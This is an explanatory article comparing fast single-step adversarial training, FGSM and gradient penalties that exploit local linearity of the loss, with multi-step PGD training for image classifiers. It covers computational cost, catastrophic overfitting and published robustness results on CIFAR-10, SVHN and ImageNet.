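# Fast adversarial training by local linearization of the loss, compared with multi-step adversarial training

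## Adversarial training and why it is expensive

Adversarial training makes a neural network robust to small, deliberately harmful changes in its input. Developers train the network on copies of the data that they have altered to make its error as large as possible, rather than on the original data alone. The method has outlasted most rival defences, but searching for those alterations makes training take several times as much computation. One family of faster methods keeps the network's loss (a measure of how wrong its answer is) nearly linear around each training input, so that a single step finds almost the worst alteration. Researchers still dispute whether these methods match the slower ones, and why training with a single step sometimes collapses.

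### The attacker and the objective

*Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) defines an adversarial example as a natural-looking input that differs from a real one by a small, well-crafted perturbation and makes the model give a wrong output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They adjusted the pixels of correctly classified images to raise the network's prediction error, and every time they obtained a near-copy that the network misclassified. Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy was still 51% with noise strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, but it fell to zero with crafted perturbations about a sixteenth as large.

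Training on random noise is a poor substitute for training on adversarial examples. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) trained MNIST networks on randomly perturbed digits. These networks still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial examples, about as many as a network trained without noise (89.4%). Training on adversarial examples cut the error to 17.9%. Random noise has no particular direction, so its effect cancels out on average. Adversarial training has to search for a harmful direction, and that search requires the extra computation.

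Most work on fast adversarial training follows the convention of defining a small perturbation by the ℓ∞ threat model, in which the attacker may change every pixel value independently by at most a radius ε. A radius of 8/255 allows a change of up to 8 units in either direction on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The permitted perturbations, written δ, fill a box around the image. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, the box has 3,072 dimensions, one for each pixel in each of three colour channels.

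Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote training against this attacker as a single optimization problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and ℓ the loss. The inner maximization, in brackets, finds the permitted perturbation that raises the loss most for one image. The outer minimization chooses weights that make this worst-case loss small on average over the data. If the worst-case loss at an image is low enough, no perturbation in the box can change the network's answer for that image, including any found by future attacks.

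Nobody knows how to solve the inner maximization exactly for networks of practical size. Most image classifiers are built from ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and set negative ones to zero. Once we fix which units are on, the network is a linear function of its input, and checking whether a wrong class can score highest is routine. But n units that could be either on or off allow up to 2ⁿ patterns. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that verifying even simple properties of such networks is NP-complete. Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, used the same construction to show that maximizing the loss over a box is NP-hard.

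Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks*, note that exact verification of a network with 5 inputs and 300 hidden neurons can take a few hours for one data point. They also proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can closely approximate the smallest adversarial perturbation in the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all pixels. Such worst-case results make a fast, exact search that works for every network very unlikely, but they don't establish how hard the problem is for a typical image classifier.

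### One training step

In practice developers settle for a good perturbation instead of the best one. The standard search is projected gradient descent, or PGD (the name has stuck although the search climbs). Each step computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel value a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any change that has left the box:

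$$\delta\;\leftarrow\;\Pi_{[-\varepsilon,\varepsilon]}\big(\delta+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x\,\ell(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\big)$$

The symbol Π means pulling δ back into the box by clipping each entry to the range from −ε to ε. PGD-K is the search with K such steps. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step of size ε from the original image, which finds the perturbation in the box that maximizes the loss if the loss is linear there.

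Mądry and colleagues trained their network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, with a radius of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and K = 7. With those settings, one training step runs as follows.

1. Draw a batch of images with their labels, and for each image a random starting δ inside the box.
2. Run the perturbed images forward through the network to get the loss, then work backward from the loss to the pixels to get the gradient.
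3. Move every pixel value by 2/255 along the sign of its gradient. Clip δ to ±8/255 and the image itself to the valid range of brightness.
4. Repeat the last two operations until the search has taken seven steps.
5. Hold the perturbations fixed, run the images forward and backward once more, this time as far as the weights, and update the weights.
6. Discard the perturbations and draw the next batch.

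The weight update treats δ as a constant, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient at an exact inner maximizer gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's assumptions fail here, since ReLU networks are not differentiable everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maximizers. They rely instead on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial examples fell consistently during training. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images, and the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. A much worse perturbation could still exist, but gradient steps apparently do not lead to it.

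### Counting the passes

Ordinary training needs one forward-backward pass through the network per batch. Each PGD step needs another full pass, which takes about as much computation as a weight update, while the random start needs no extra pass. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) therefore calculated in *Adversarial Training for Free!* that PGD-K training takes roughly K + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training.

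| Training | Passes to find δ | Passes to update weights | Total per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| PGD-7 | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| PGD-10 | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| PGD-K | K | 1 | K + 1 |

Published estimates of the overhead differ slightly because some leave out the weight update. Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient local linearity regularization to overcome catastrophic overfitting*, call ten steps typical and put the overhead at a factor of ten, but including the weight update makes it eleven. Training time matches this count only roughly. In the comparison by Shafahi and colleagues, PGD-7 training on CIFAR-10 took about seven times as long as ordinary training, while the count gives eight.

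The CIFAR-10 schedule in *FastAT Benchmark* (Pan and Yao, 2026) has 100 epochs, or full runs through the 49,000 training images, in batches of 128, which makes about 38,000 weight updates. On this schedule, ordinary training would need about 38,000 forward-backward passes, FGSM training about 77,000 and PGD-10 training more than 420,000.

Adversarial training needs a separate search for each image, because the maximum in its objective is inside the average and the worst perturbation depends on the image's content and label. If the attacker had to choose one δ for the whole dataset, a developer could alternate a step on δ with a step on the weights. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020), in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, point out that this standard method does not apply here and that each maximization needs its own solution. A graphics processor can handle the images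 of a batch in parallel, but it must run the K steps for each image in sequence, because each step starts where the previous one ended.

Storing perturbations for the next epoch does not solve the problem either, because every weight update changes the loss around every image, and random cropping and flipping mean that the same photograph rarely comes back in the same form. Goodfellow and colleagues continually regenerated their adversarial examples so that they would work against the current model. Some fast methods still reuse old perturbations as starting points, which are outdated but reduce the number of passes needed.

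The factor of K + 1 multiplies a base amount of compute that grows with the size of the network and of the images. A convolutional layer applies its filters at every position, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has 49 times as many positions as one of 32 by 32. Robustness also seems to require larger networks. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up predicting the same class for every input, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers.

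The number of steps may also have to rise. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (Qin, Martens and colleagues, 2019) reports that effective adversarial training on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, often takes many steps. Early projects at that scale used 53 and 128 data-centre processors, according to Shafahi and colleagues, who considered such clusters far beyond the reach of most organizations.

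### Datasets, radii and measures of robustness

Most experiments use CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. CIFAR-100 has the same number and size of images but 100 classes, so each class has only 500 training images. SVHN contains 32 by 32 images of digits cropped from photographs of house numbers. Tiny-ImageNet has 200 classes of 64 by 64 images. Developers use ImageNet to test whether a method scales. It has 1,000 classes, and they usually crop its images to about 224 by 224.

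The usual radius for the CIFAR datasets is 8/255. To find where a method breaks, researchers raise it to 16/255, and Abad Rocamora and colleagues go up to 26/255. On ImageNet, 2/255 and 4/255 are common. Robustness stops being meaningful at very large radii, because an attacker who can shift each pixel by more than half the brightness range can turn any picture into a uniform grey.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a named attack at a named radius. Shafahi and colleagues' CIFAR-10 results at a radius of 8/255 show why researchers report both. An ordinary network reached 95.0% clean accuracy but 0.0% robust accuracy under PGD-20, a 20-step attack at test time. A network trained with PGD-7 reached 87.3% clean and 45.8% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, PGD-7 training gave 59.9% clean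 and 22.8% robust accuracy, compared with 78.8% and zero for ordinary training. Even this computationally heavy training makes a network only partly robust, and it lowers accuracy on unaltered images.

A robust accuracy figure means little unless the attack is named. The network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD-7 scored 56.1% against FGSM, 50.0% against PGD-7 and 45.8% against PGD-20. Each figure is an upper bound on the true robustness, because a successful attack proves that an adversarial example exists, but an attack can also fail when one exists.

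For this reason the field has largely settled on AutoAttack (AA), a fixed set of four attacks introduced in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020). Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one with the usual loss and one with a loss that doesn't change when the network's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses no gradients and only queries the network, up to 5,000 times per image. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models and found lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but two cases. The difference was more than ten points for 13 models. Sound models lose less accuracy. For example, a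 PGD-trained network in Pan and Yao's benchmark went from 46.3% under a 50-step PGD attack to 44.3% under AutoAttack.

Large gaps of this kind often come from gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation, in which a model looks robust because its gradients don't guide the attack to the adversarial inputs that exist. The loss surface may be so convoluted that a few gradient steps don't find these inputs, or so flat that the gradient vanishes. Croce and Hein found a model with such a flat loss surface that almost every entry of the gradient was zero. PGD was useless against it until they divided the model's outputs by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions.

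*Fast Is Better than Free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named a failure of single-step training "catastrophic overfitting". Robust accuracy against PGD suddenly drops to about zero during training, while the single-step attack used for training still fails against the network. In one FGSM run on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, the collapse came around epoch 23. Test accuracy fell from 40.1% to 0.0% under PGD but rose from 43.5% to 86.7% under FGSM, so a developer who tracked only FGSM accuracy would have mistaken the collapse for an improvement.

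## Replacing the search with a linear approximation

PGD takes many steps because the gradient at one point describes the loss only near that point. FGSM's single step relies on the gradient staying the same across the whole box.

### Deriving the single step

Write g for the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels at the original image. A first-order Taylor expansion predicts the loss nearby from its value and slope at x:

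$$\ell(x+\delta)\;\approx\;\ell(x)+g^{\top}\delta\;=\;\ell(x)+\sum_i g_i\,\delta_i$$

Each pixel value contributes its own term to the sum, and the attacker may choose each δᵢ independently between −ε and ε. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is therefore ε|gᵢ|, and the attacker reaches it by moving the pixel the full distance ε in the direction of its gradient's sign. Doing this for every pixel gives

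$$\delta^{*}=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g),\qquad \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} g^{\top}\delta=\varepsilon\sum_i|g_i|=\varepsilon\|g\|_1$$

The first expression is the FGSM perturbation, and the second is the predicted rise in the loss. If an input has two pixels, the gradient is (1, −0.5) and the radius is 0.1, FGSM moves the input by (0.1, −0.1), and the predicted rise is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.15.

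A real image has thousands of such terms, all with the same sign. If each pixel value instead moved up or down by ε at random, the typical change in the loss would be smaller by a factor of √d, assuming d pixel values with gradients of equal size. For a CIFAR-10 image, that factor is about 55.

The same reasoning applies to other limits on the attacker. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, show that the predicted rise is ε times the dual norm of the gradient. If the limit is on the perturbation's Euclidean length (the ℓ2 norm), the attacker's best perturbation points along the gradient and the predicted rise is ε‖g‖₂.

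### What the approximation leaves out

The next term of the expansion measures how far the prediction can go wrong:

$$\ell(x+\delta)=\ell(x)+g^{\top}\delta+\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta+\dots,\qquad \big|\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H\,\delta\big|\le\tfrac12\,\kappa\,\|\delta\|_2^2$$

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the gradient changes as the input changes. κ is the curvature in the most strongly curved direction. The possible error therefore grows in proportion to κ and to the square of the perturbation's Euclidean length.

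FGSM produces long perturbations, which can make the linear approximation less accurate. It moves every pixel value with a nonzero gradient to its limit, so the perturbation has Euclidean length √d·ε, the longest that fits in the box. For a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255, with pixel values from 0 to 1, that length is about 1.74, although no single value moves by more than about 0.03. Doubling ε doubles the predicted rise in loss but quadruples the bound on the quadratic error. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that random starting points help single-step training because they shorten the perturbation on average, which makes the linear approximation more accurate.

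FGSM can find the best perturbation even when the loss is curved. If the Hessian in the two-pixel example has −2 in both diagonal entries and zeros elsewhere, the quadratic term at FGSM's perturbation, (0.1, −0.1), is ½(−0.02 − 0.02) = −0.02. The loss therefore rises by 0.13 instead of the predicted 0.15. But it still increases all the way to that corner of the box, and no other permitted perturbation raises it more. In general, FGSM finds the exact maximum whenever each pixel's gradient keeps the same sign throughout the box, which is a weaker condition than linearity.

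At a radius of 0.5 the condition fails. The predicted rise is 0.75, but the true rise at the corner is only 0.25. Moving the second pixel by −0.25 instead of −0.5 would raise the loss by 0.3125.

FGSM can miss a harmful example entirely. Suppose an image has one pixel, and moving it by δ changes the loss by 3·sin(πδ/ε). The slope at the original image is positive, so FGSM steps to δ = ε, where the sine is zero again and the loss hasn't risen. At δ = ε/2, the loss is higher by 3. PGD starting from the original image with steps of ε/4 would reach this peak in two steps. Training with FGSM would use the harmless example at ε and do nothing about the harmful one at ε/2.

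Real networks bend in the direction that FGSM takes. A ReLU network divides the input space into regions and is linear within each, so it bends only where regions meet. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their FGSM examples lie in different regions, and that networks are significantly more non-linear on the way to an FGSM example than in a random direction. This counts against the proposal by Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial examples exist because networks are too linear. It is weaker evidence against FGSM as an attack, because a network's output can bend slightly many times along a path and still be nearly linear.

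### Linearity as an assumption and as a goal

A developer who uses FGSM on an ordinary network assumes that the loss is close enough to linear. Qin and colleagues instead trained the network to make its loss more linear, by adding a penalty to the training objective on the linearity error γ, the largest gap in the box between the true loss and its linear prediction.

Linearity alone doesn't make a network robust. Logistic regression scores an input by a weighted sum of its pixels, so FGSM finds the exact worst perturbation for it. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell handwritten threes from sevens. It misclassified 1.6% of unaltered digits but 99% of FGSM examples at a radius of a quarter of the brightness range.

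A small gradient is needed as well. Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, derived a condition that combines the two requirements. Let m be the margin, the correct class's score minus the highest other score, and let g now be the gradient of −m. No perturbation in the box can change the answer if

$$\varepsilon\|g\|_1+\omega(\varepsilon)<m$$

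where ω(ε) is the largest amount by which the true value can exceed its linear prediction. The condition also explains why some defences with small gradients are worthless. Dividing all of a network's outputs by ten makes the gradient ten times smaller, but it shrinks the margin by the same factor. For real networks nobody can compute ω exactly. Finlay and Oberman estimated it from samples, and the resulting bound failed on some test images.

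### Penalizing the gradient

If the loss is linear in the box, the inner maximization has the answer ℓ(x) + ε‖g‖₁, and adversarial training becomes ordinary training with a penalty on the size of the gradient:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\ell(x,y;\theta)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_x\ell(x,y;\theta)\|_1\Big]$$

Goodfellow and colleagues trained on the average of the clean loss and the FGSM loss. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that this halves the weight of the penalty to ε/2.

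The two methods differ when the loss is curved, because FGSM training uses the true loss at a corner of the box, while the gradient penalty uses only the slope at the image. In the sine example, the FGSM step does not raise the loss, but the slope predicts a rise of 3π, or about 9.4, so the penalty would act strongly on that image. The penalty would not detect a loss that is flat at the image but steep a little further out.

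Drucker and Le Cun proposed the penalty in the early 1990s, before adversarial examples were discovered, to help networks generalize to new data. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, tried it as a defence, penalizing the squared ℓ2 norm of the gradient in small networks for digits and letters. Their networks resisted adversarial examples made for other models, and at large radii they often did so better than FGSM-trained networks. The defence seemed weak against examples made for the penalized networks themselves. The accuracy figures also come from single-step attacks, so they are little evidence of robustness to a proper search.

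To test the theory more directly, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained many copies of a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 using gradient penalties, single-step adversarial examples or PGD-7, and varied the strength of each method. All three methods gave nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability. But they attacked these networks at a radius of 0.5% of the brightness range, about 1.3/255, where the quadratic error stays small, so the agreement may not hold at 8/255.

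Their experiments also revealed two difficulties for gradient penalties. As training went on, the gradients shrank on the training images but grew on the test images. The ℓ1 norm of the gradient also grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so going from 32 by 32 to 224 by 224 pixels would make it seven times larger. They proved this scaling for networks at the start of training, and it persisted after training on enlarged CIFAR-10 images unless the regularization was strong.

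### Double backpropagation

To train with a gradient penalty, a developer must know how the penalty changes with each weight. The penalty is itself made from a derivative, so this means differentiating twice, first with respect to the pixels and then with respect to the weights. A network with one weight per layer shows what is involved. Let its output be w₂·s(w₁x), where s is the activation function. The gradient with respect to the input, and the derivative of that gradient with respect to w₁, are

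$$g=w_1w_2\,s'(w_1x),\qquad \frac{\partial g}{\partial w_1}=w_2\,s'(w_1x)+w_1w_2\,x\,s''(w_1x)$$

The weight w₁ affects g directly and also through the activation, which is where the second derivative s″ comes from. For a large network the full table of such derivatives would have one entry for every pair of a weight and a pixel. With ten million weights and 3,072 pixel values, that is about 30 billion entries. Double backpropagation gets the required sums without building the table:

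1. Run the image forward through the network, store the intermediate values and compute the loss.
2. Work backward from the loss to the pixels to get g. Keep a record of this computation too.
3. Compute the penalty from g, and its derivative with respect to g. For an ℓ1 penalty the derivative is sign(g).
4. Go through the recorded backward computation in reverse, from the pixels up to the output, collecting each weight's direct effect on g.
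5. Go through the original forward computation in reverse, from the output down to the first layer, collecting the effects that pass through the activations.
6. Add the derivatives of the ordinary loss and update the weights.

In *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (2019), Etmann describes this as ordinary backpropagation through a network twice as deep. For a network with L layers, he counts 4L − 1 applications of a layer's linear map (or its transpose), compared with 2L − 1 without the penalty. With 18 layers, that is 71 instead of 35. Ollivier had already given a similar method in *Auto-encoders* (2014), which computes the derivatives of any backpropagated quantity with one forward and two backward passes.

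The overhead is larger for linearity penalties that compare the loss or its gradient at several points. Abad Rocamora and colleagues say that two such methods, LLR and GradAlign, take three times as long as FGSM training because of double backpropagation.

FGSM training avoids the second differentiation by holding the perturbation δ fixed and taking the weight gradient at the shifted image. This gradient equals the weight gradient of the penalized objective to first order. Holding δ fixed doesn't change the gradient, because the derivative of the sign function is zero wherever it exists.

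### Estimating the gradient's size with a small step

Finlay and Oberman found a cheaper way to penalize the gradient. They measure the slope by taking a short step and seeing how much the loss changes:

$$\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_2^2\;\approx\;\left(\frac{\ell(x+h\,d)-\ell(x)}{h}\right)^2,\qquad d=\frac{\nabla_x\ell(x)}{\|\nabla_x\ell(x)\|_2}$$

One pass gives the direction d, which is then treated as a constant, and a second round of ordinary backpropagation gives the weight update. For ℓ∞ attacks, replacing d with sign(g)/√d′, where d′ is the number of pixel values, yields a squared ℓ1 penalty. On CIFAR-10 networks, this two-pass method was roughly 50% faster than double backpropagation.

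They trained on CIFAR-10 and attacked 1,000 test images with four methods, counting an image as robust only if all four failed:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust at 2/255 | Robust at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 |
| PGD-7, radius 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 |
| PGD-7, radius 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 |
| Gradient penalty | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 |

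Finlay and Oberman call the penalty competitive with adversarial training. This description is fair at 2/255, where the penalty comes within two points of the best PGD-7 network in less than half the time. At 8/255, the penalty is almost 13 points behind, although it keeps more clean accuracy.

They also argue that the finite step discourages curvature, since any bend in the loss along the step adds to the measured slope. This effect can only be very local, because their step is h = 0.01 long, while an FGSM perturbation at 8/255 is more than 170 times as long if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

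Their penalized network took 34 hours to train on ImageNet with four consumer graphics processors, compared with 20 hours for ordinary training. The correct class was among its top five guesses for 47% of attacked images when perturbations were limited to 2/255, and for 4% when the limit was 8/255. They had no PGD-trained network to compare it with because training one would have taken too long.

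### How far gradient penalties go on ImageNet

For several years these results made gradient penalties look like a poor substitute for adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, got much better results from nearly the same penalty. They trained a Swin Transformer, a modern image classifier with smooth activation functions, on unaltered ImageNet images with an ℓ1 gradient penalty and exact double backpropagation. Under AutoAttack at 4/255, the model reached 51.6% robust accuracy, compared with 56.1% for the same architecture trained with PGD-3. Its clean accuracy was 77.8%, compared with 77.2% for PGD-3. Each training batch took 1.85 seconds, compared with 2.94 for PGD-3 and 0.75 for ordinary training.

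The activation function turned out to matter a great deal. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a pretrained ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, and swapped its ReLU units for one of two smooth alternatives, GELU and SiLU. They then trained copies of each version with both methods. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was:

| Activation | Gradient penalty | PGD-3 |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 6.8% | 31.6% |
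| GELU | 30.0% | 32.6% |
| SiLU | 30.6% | 33.4% |

With ReLU, the penalty also reduced clean accuracy to 17%. The one-weight example suggests why. A ReLU's second derivative is zero except at the kink, where it doesn't exist, so the s″ term drops out of the weight update. The update then doesn't account for how moving a kink would change the gradient, and the penalty jumps whenever a unit switches on or off. The ResNet-50 result shows that a penalty strong enough for ImageNet can fail badly on a ReLU network. Etmann had expected the jumps to cause little trouble in practice because averaging over a batch smooths them out, but he tested this on a toy problem.

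Besides smooth activations, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues needed an adaptive optimizer and a very low initial learning rate, without which training could collapse even on smooth networks. All their networks started from pretrained weights, so the result doesn't establish that the penalty works when training from scratch.

A heavier penalty narrowed the gap to PGD-3 from 4.5 to 3.6 points but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. Under a 100-step PGD attack, the gap widened as the test radius grew, though it stayed below ten points. One would expect this because the penalty acts only at the image itself, so robustness at a larger radius depends more on the network's own smoothness across the rest of the box.

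## The case for training with several steps

A multi-step search doesn't need the loss to be linear, because it measures the gradient again after every move. The main argument for the extra computation is that a network can learn to make a short search fail without becoming robust. Training lowers the loss only at the perturbed images that the search finds. It can do so by lowering the loss throughout the box, which is what the developer wants, or by bending the loss so that the search ends at a harmless point, as in the sine example. Bending the loss easily defeats a single gradient step, but it works much less well against a search that measures the gradient eight or ten times, because that search can turn when the loss bends.

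### How many steps are enough

Qin and colleagues trained the same network five times on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255, varying the number of steps in the search. They used a Wide-ResNet-28-10, a convolutional network with 28 layers, each ten times the usual width. They then attacked each network with a much heavier search, which targets each wrong class in turn, takes 200 steps and starts from 20 random points. During training, they also estimated the linearity error γ on the training images, using a separate 50-step search for the worst gap.

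| Steps in training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Linearity error γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84.4% | 0.0% | around 10 |
| 2 | 83.7% | 0.0% | around 10 |
| 4 | 87.7% | 45.9% | around 0.1 |
| 8 | 87.2% | 46.0% | around 0.1 |
| 16 | 86.8% | 46.1% | around 0.1 |

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network assigns to the correct class. A network that assigns equal probability to all ten classes has a loss of 2.3, so a linearity error of 10 means that the linear prediction is useless somewhere in the box. An error of 0.1 makes little difference to the answer for most images.

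The two broken networks were only a few points behind the others in clean accuracy, so a developer looking at that measure would not have noticed the problem. In a second pair of runs with a slightly narrower network, training with one or two steps again gave zero robust accuracy. The loss around a test image was jagged, and the perturbation that Qin and colleagues found for the two-step network looked like random noise, which they take as a sign of gradient masking.

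The experiment supports training with several steps, but not many. Going from two steps to four raised robustness from zero to 45.9%, while going from four to sixteen added 0.2 points. Multi-step training had also made the loss nearly linear without any penalty for curvature, and this observation led Qin and colleagues to try training for linearity directly.

### The collapse, epoch by epoch

Finding when a short search stops working requires measurements during training as well as final accuracies. Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed a smaller network, a ResNet-18, through FGSM training on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. This is the run in which PGD accuracy dropped to zero around epoch 23 while FGSM accuracy doubled. They also recorded the gradient alignment, which is the cosine between the loss gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in its box. It equals 1 if the loss is linear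 in the box and is close to 0 if the gradients' directions are unrelated.

Gradient alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, which means the angle between the two gradients grew from about 18 degrees to about 87. At the same point in training, the perturbations that FGSM and PGD found for the same image stopped resembling each other. There is a separate dispute over whether the loss of linearity causes the collapse or only accompanies it.

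Until then, the average loss that PGD found had never been more than 5% above the average loss that FGSM found. Extra steps would therefore have helped very little for most of the run, but they became essential within an epoch. In a parallel run with PGD-10, the alignment declined gradually, with no sudden drop. An obvious way to save computation is to begin with FGSM and switch to PGD later. Andriushchenko and Flammarion mention an earlier proposal of this kind, but object that in the worst case it takes as much computation as using PGD throughout.

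They also tested whether PGD protects the network by training it on more varied perturbations, since PGD can stop anywhere in the box while FGSM always ends at a corner. They ran PGD-10 as usual but pushed each finished perturbation to a corner before training on it. Robust accuracy was 50.6%, compared with 50.5% for ordinary PGD-10 and zero for FGSM. The variety evidently didn't matter. PGD-10 protected the network because it computed the gradient more than once to choose each corner, which is direct evidence for training with several steps.

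### Two steps with better tuning

The same researchers also produced the best evidence against the need for many steps. Their PGD-2 takes two steps, each half the radius, starting from the original image. They trained five networks for each setting and attacked them using 50-step PGD with ten restarts. The table gives the mean robust accuracy and its standard deviation over the five runs.

| Dataset and radius | PGD-2 | PGD-10 |
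|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.43 ± 0.40% | 50.04 ± 0.79% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 9.92 ± 14.00% | 33.24 ± 0.52% |
| SVHN, 8/255 | 47.28 ± 0.26% | 52.08 ± 0.49% |
| SVHN, 12/255 | 14.30 ± 13.34% | 38.32 ± 0.38% |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, training with two steps instead of ten is a good trade-off, since it loses only 1.6 points of robust accuracy and needs three passes per batch instead of eleven. At 16/255, the standard deviation of PGD-2's robust accuracy is larger than its mean, which happens when some runs keep much of their robustness and others lose nearly all of it. A developer who trains only one network at that radius therefore risks getting one with almost no robustness. SVHN follows the same pattern, although the gap is already about five points at 8/255.

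Qin and colleagues got 0% from two-step training at 8/255. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 48%, and suggest that the difference comes from the learning-rate schedule, the rule for taking a step and the step size.

Qin and colleagues trained for 110 epochs and kept the learning rate high for the first 100. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained for 30 epochs, with a learning rate that rises and then falls. They think such a short schedule can work as a form of early stopping, because training ends before a collapse has time to happen.

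The steps were also very different. Qin and colleagues list the Adam optimizer with a step size of 0.1 for their CIFAR-10 training. Adam rescales each entry of the gradient, so its first step moves nearly every pixel value by about the full step size. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the box at 8/255 is only 0.063 wide. The first step would overshoot it, and clipping would leave almost every pixel value at its limit, which is close to what FGSM does. The second gradient would then come from a corner of the box.

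With two steps of ε/2, the first step stops halfway to the corner, where the search computes a new gradient. The second step moves a pixel value to the limit if its gradient has kept its sign and back to where it began if the sign has flipped, so the second gradient affects the result.

With only two steps, robust accuracy is sensitive to the starting point and step size. Adding a random starting point to PGD-2 with steps of ε/2 lowered robust accuracy to 45.1%. Two steps of this size can move a pixel value by at most ε, so a pixel that starts at the wrong edge of the allowed range can get no further than the middle. Doubling the step size brought robust accuracy back to 48.1%.

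Nobody has changed these factors one at a time to see which of them explains the difference between 48% and zero. The two groups also used networks of different widths, but width alone probably doesn't explain it. Two-step training did not collapse when Shafahi and colleagues trained a similarly wide network on CIFAR-100 with PGD-2, using code that takes sign-based steps. That network reached 17.1% robust accuracy under PGD-20, compared with 22.8% for PGD-7 training.

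Step size may also explain part of the steady rise in robustness with the number of steps that some studies report. In *You Only Propagate Once*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and measured 32.5% robust accuracy with PGD-3, 37.8% with PGD-5 and 41.6% with PGD-10. Andriushchenko and Flammarion got 48.4% from the same kind of network with PGD-2, under a stronger attack, and suspect that step size explains the difference. Three steps of 2/255 from the original image, for example, can't change a pixel by more than 6/255, so the network never trains on the edge of a larger box.

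The same caution applies to *TAET* (2025), a study of datasets in which some classes have far fewer images than others. Increasing the number of training steps from five to ten raised accuracy under AutoAttack from 19.8% to 31.2% and the time per epoch from 54 to 85 seconds. Thirty steps took 208 seconds per epoch, and *TAET* uses ten as a practical compromise. If the step size stayed the same, part of the gain from five to ten steps came from letting the attack move further from the original image, rather than from a better search.

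### Recycling the gradients

Several methods keep the repeated search but reduce the computation it needs, without adding a curvature penalty. The best known is the "free" adversarial training of Shafahi and colleagues. The backward pass that computes gradients for a network's weights can also produce the gradient for the pixels with almost no extra computation. Ordinary PGD training computes the two separately. Free training uses both gradients from each pass, updating the weights to lower the loss and the perturbation to raise it.

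One pass allows only one step on the perturbation, so the method trains on each batch m times in a row and carries δ over between repetitions. It divides the number of epochs by m to keep the total number of passes the same as in ordinary training. Each step has the full size ε, and the search for each new batch starts from the perturbations computed for the previous batch's images.

Repeating batches could make a network forget what it learned from earlier ones. Shafahi and colleagues checked this by repeating batches in training without perturbations. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell as the number of repetitions grew, but with 16 repetitions it was still above the 87.3% of a network trained with PGD-7.

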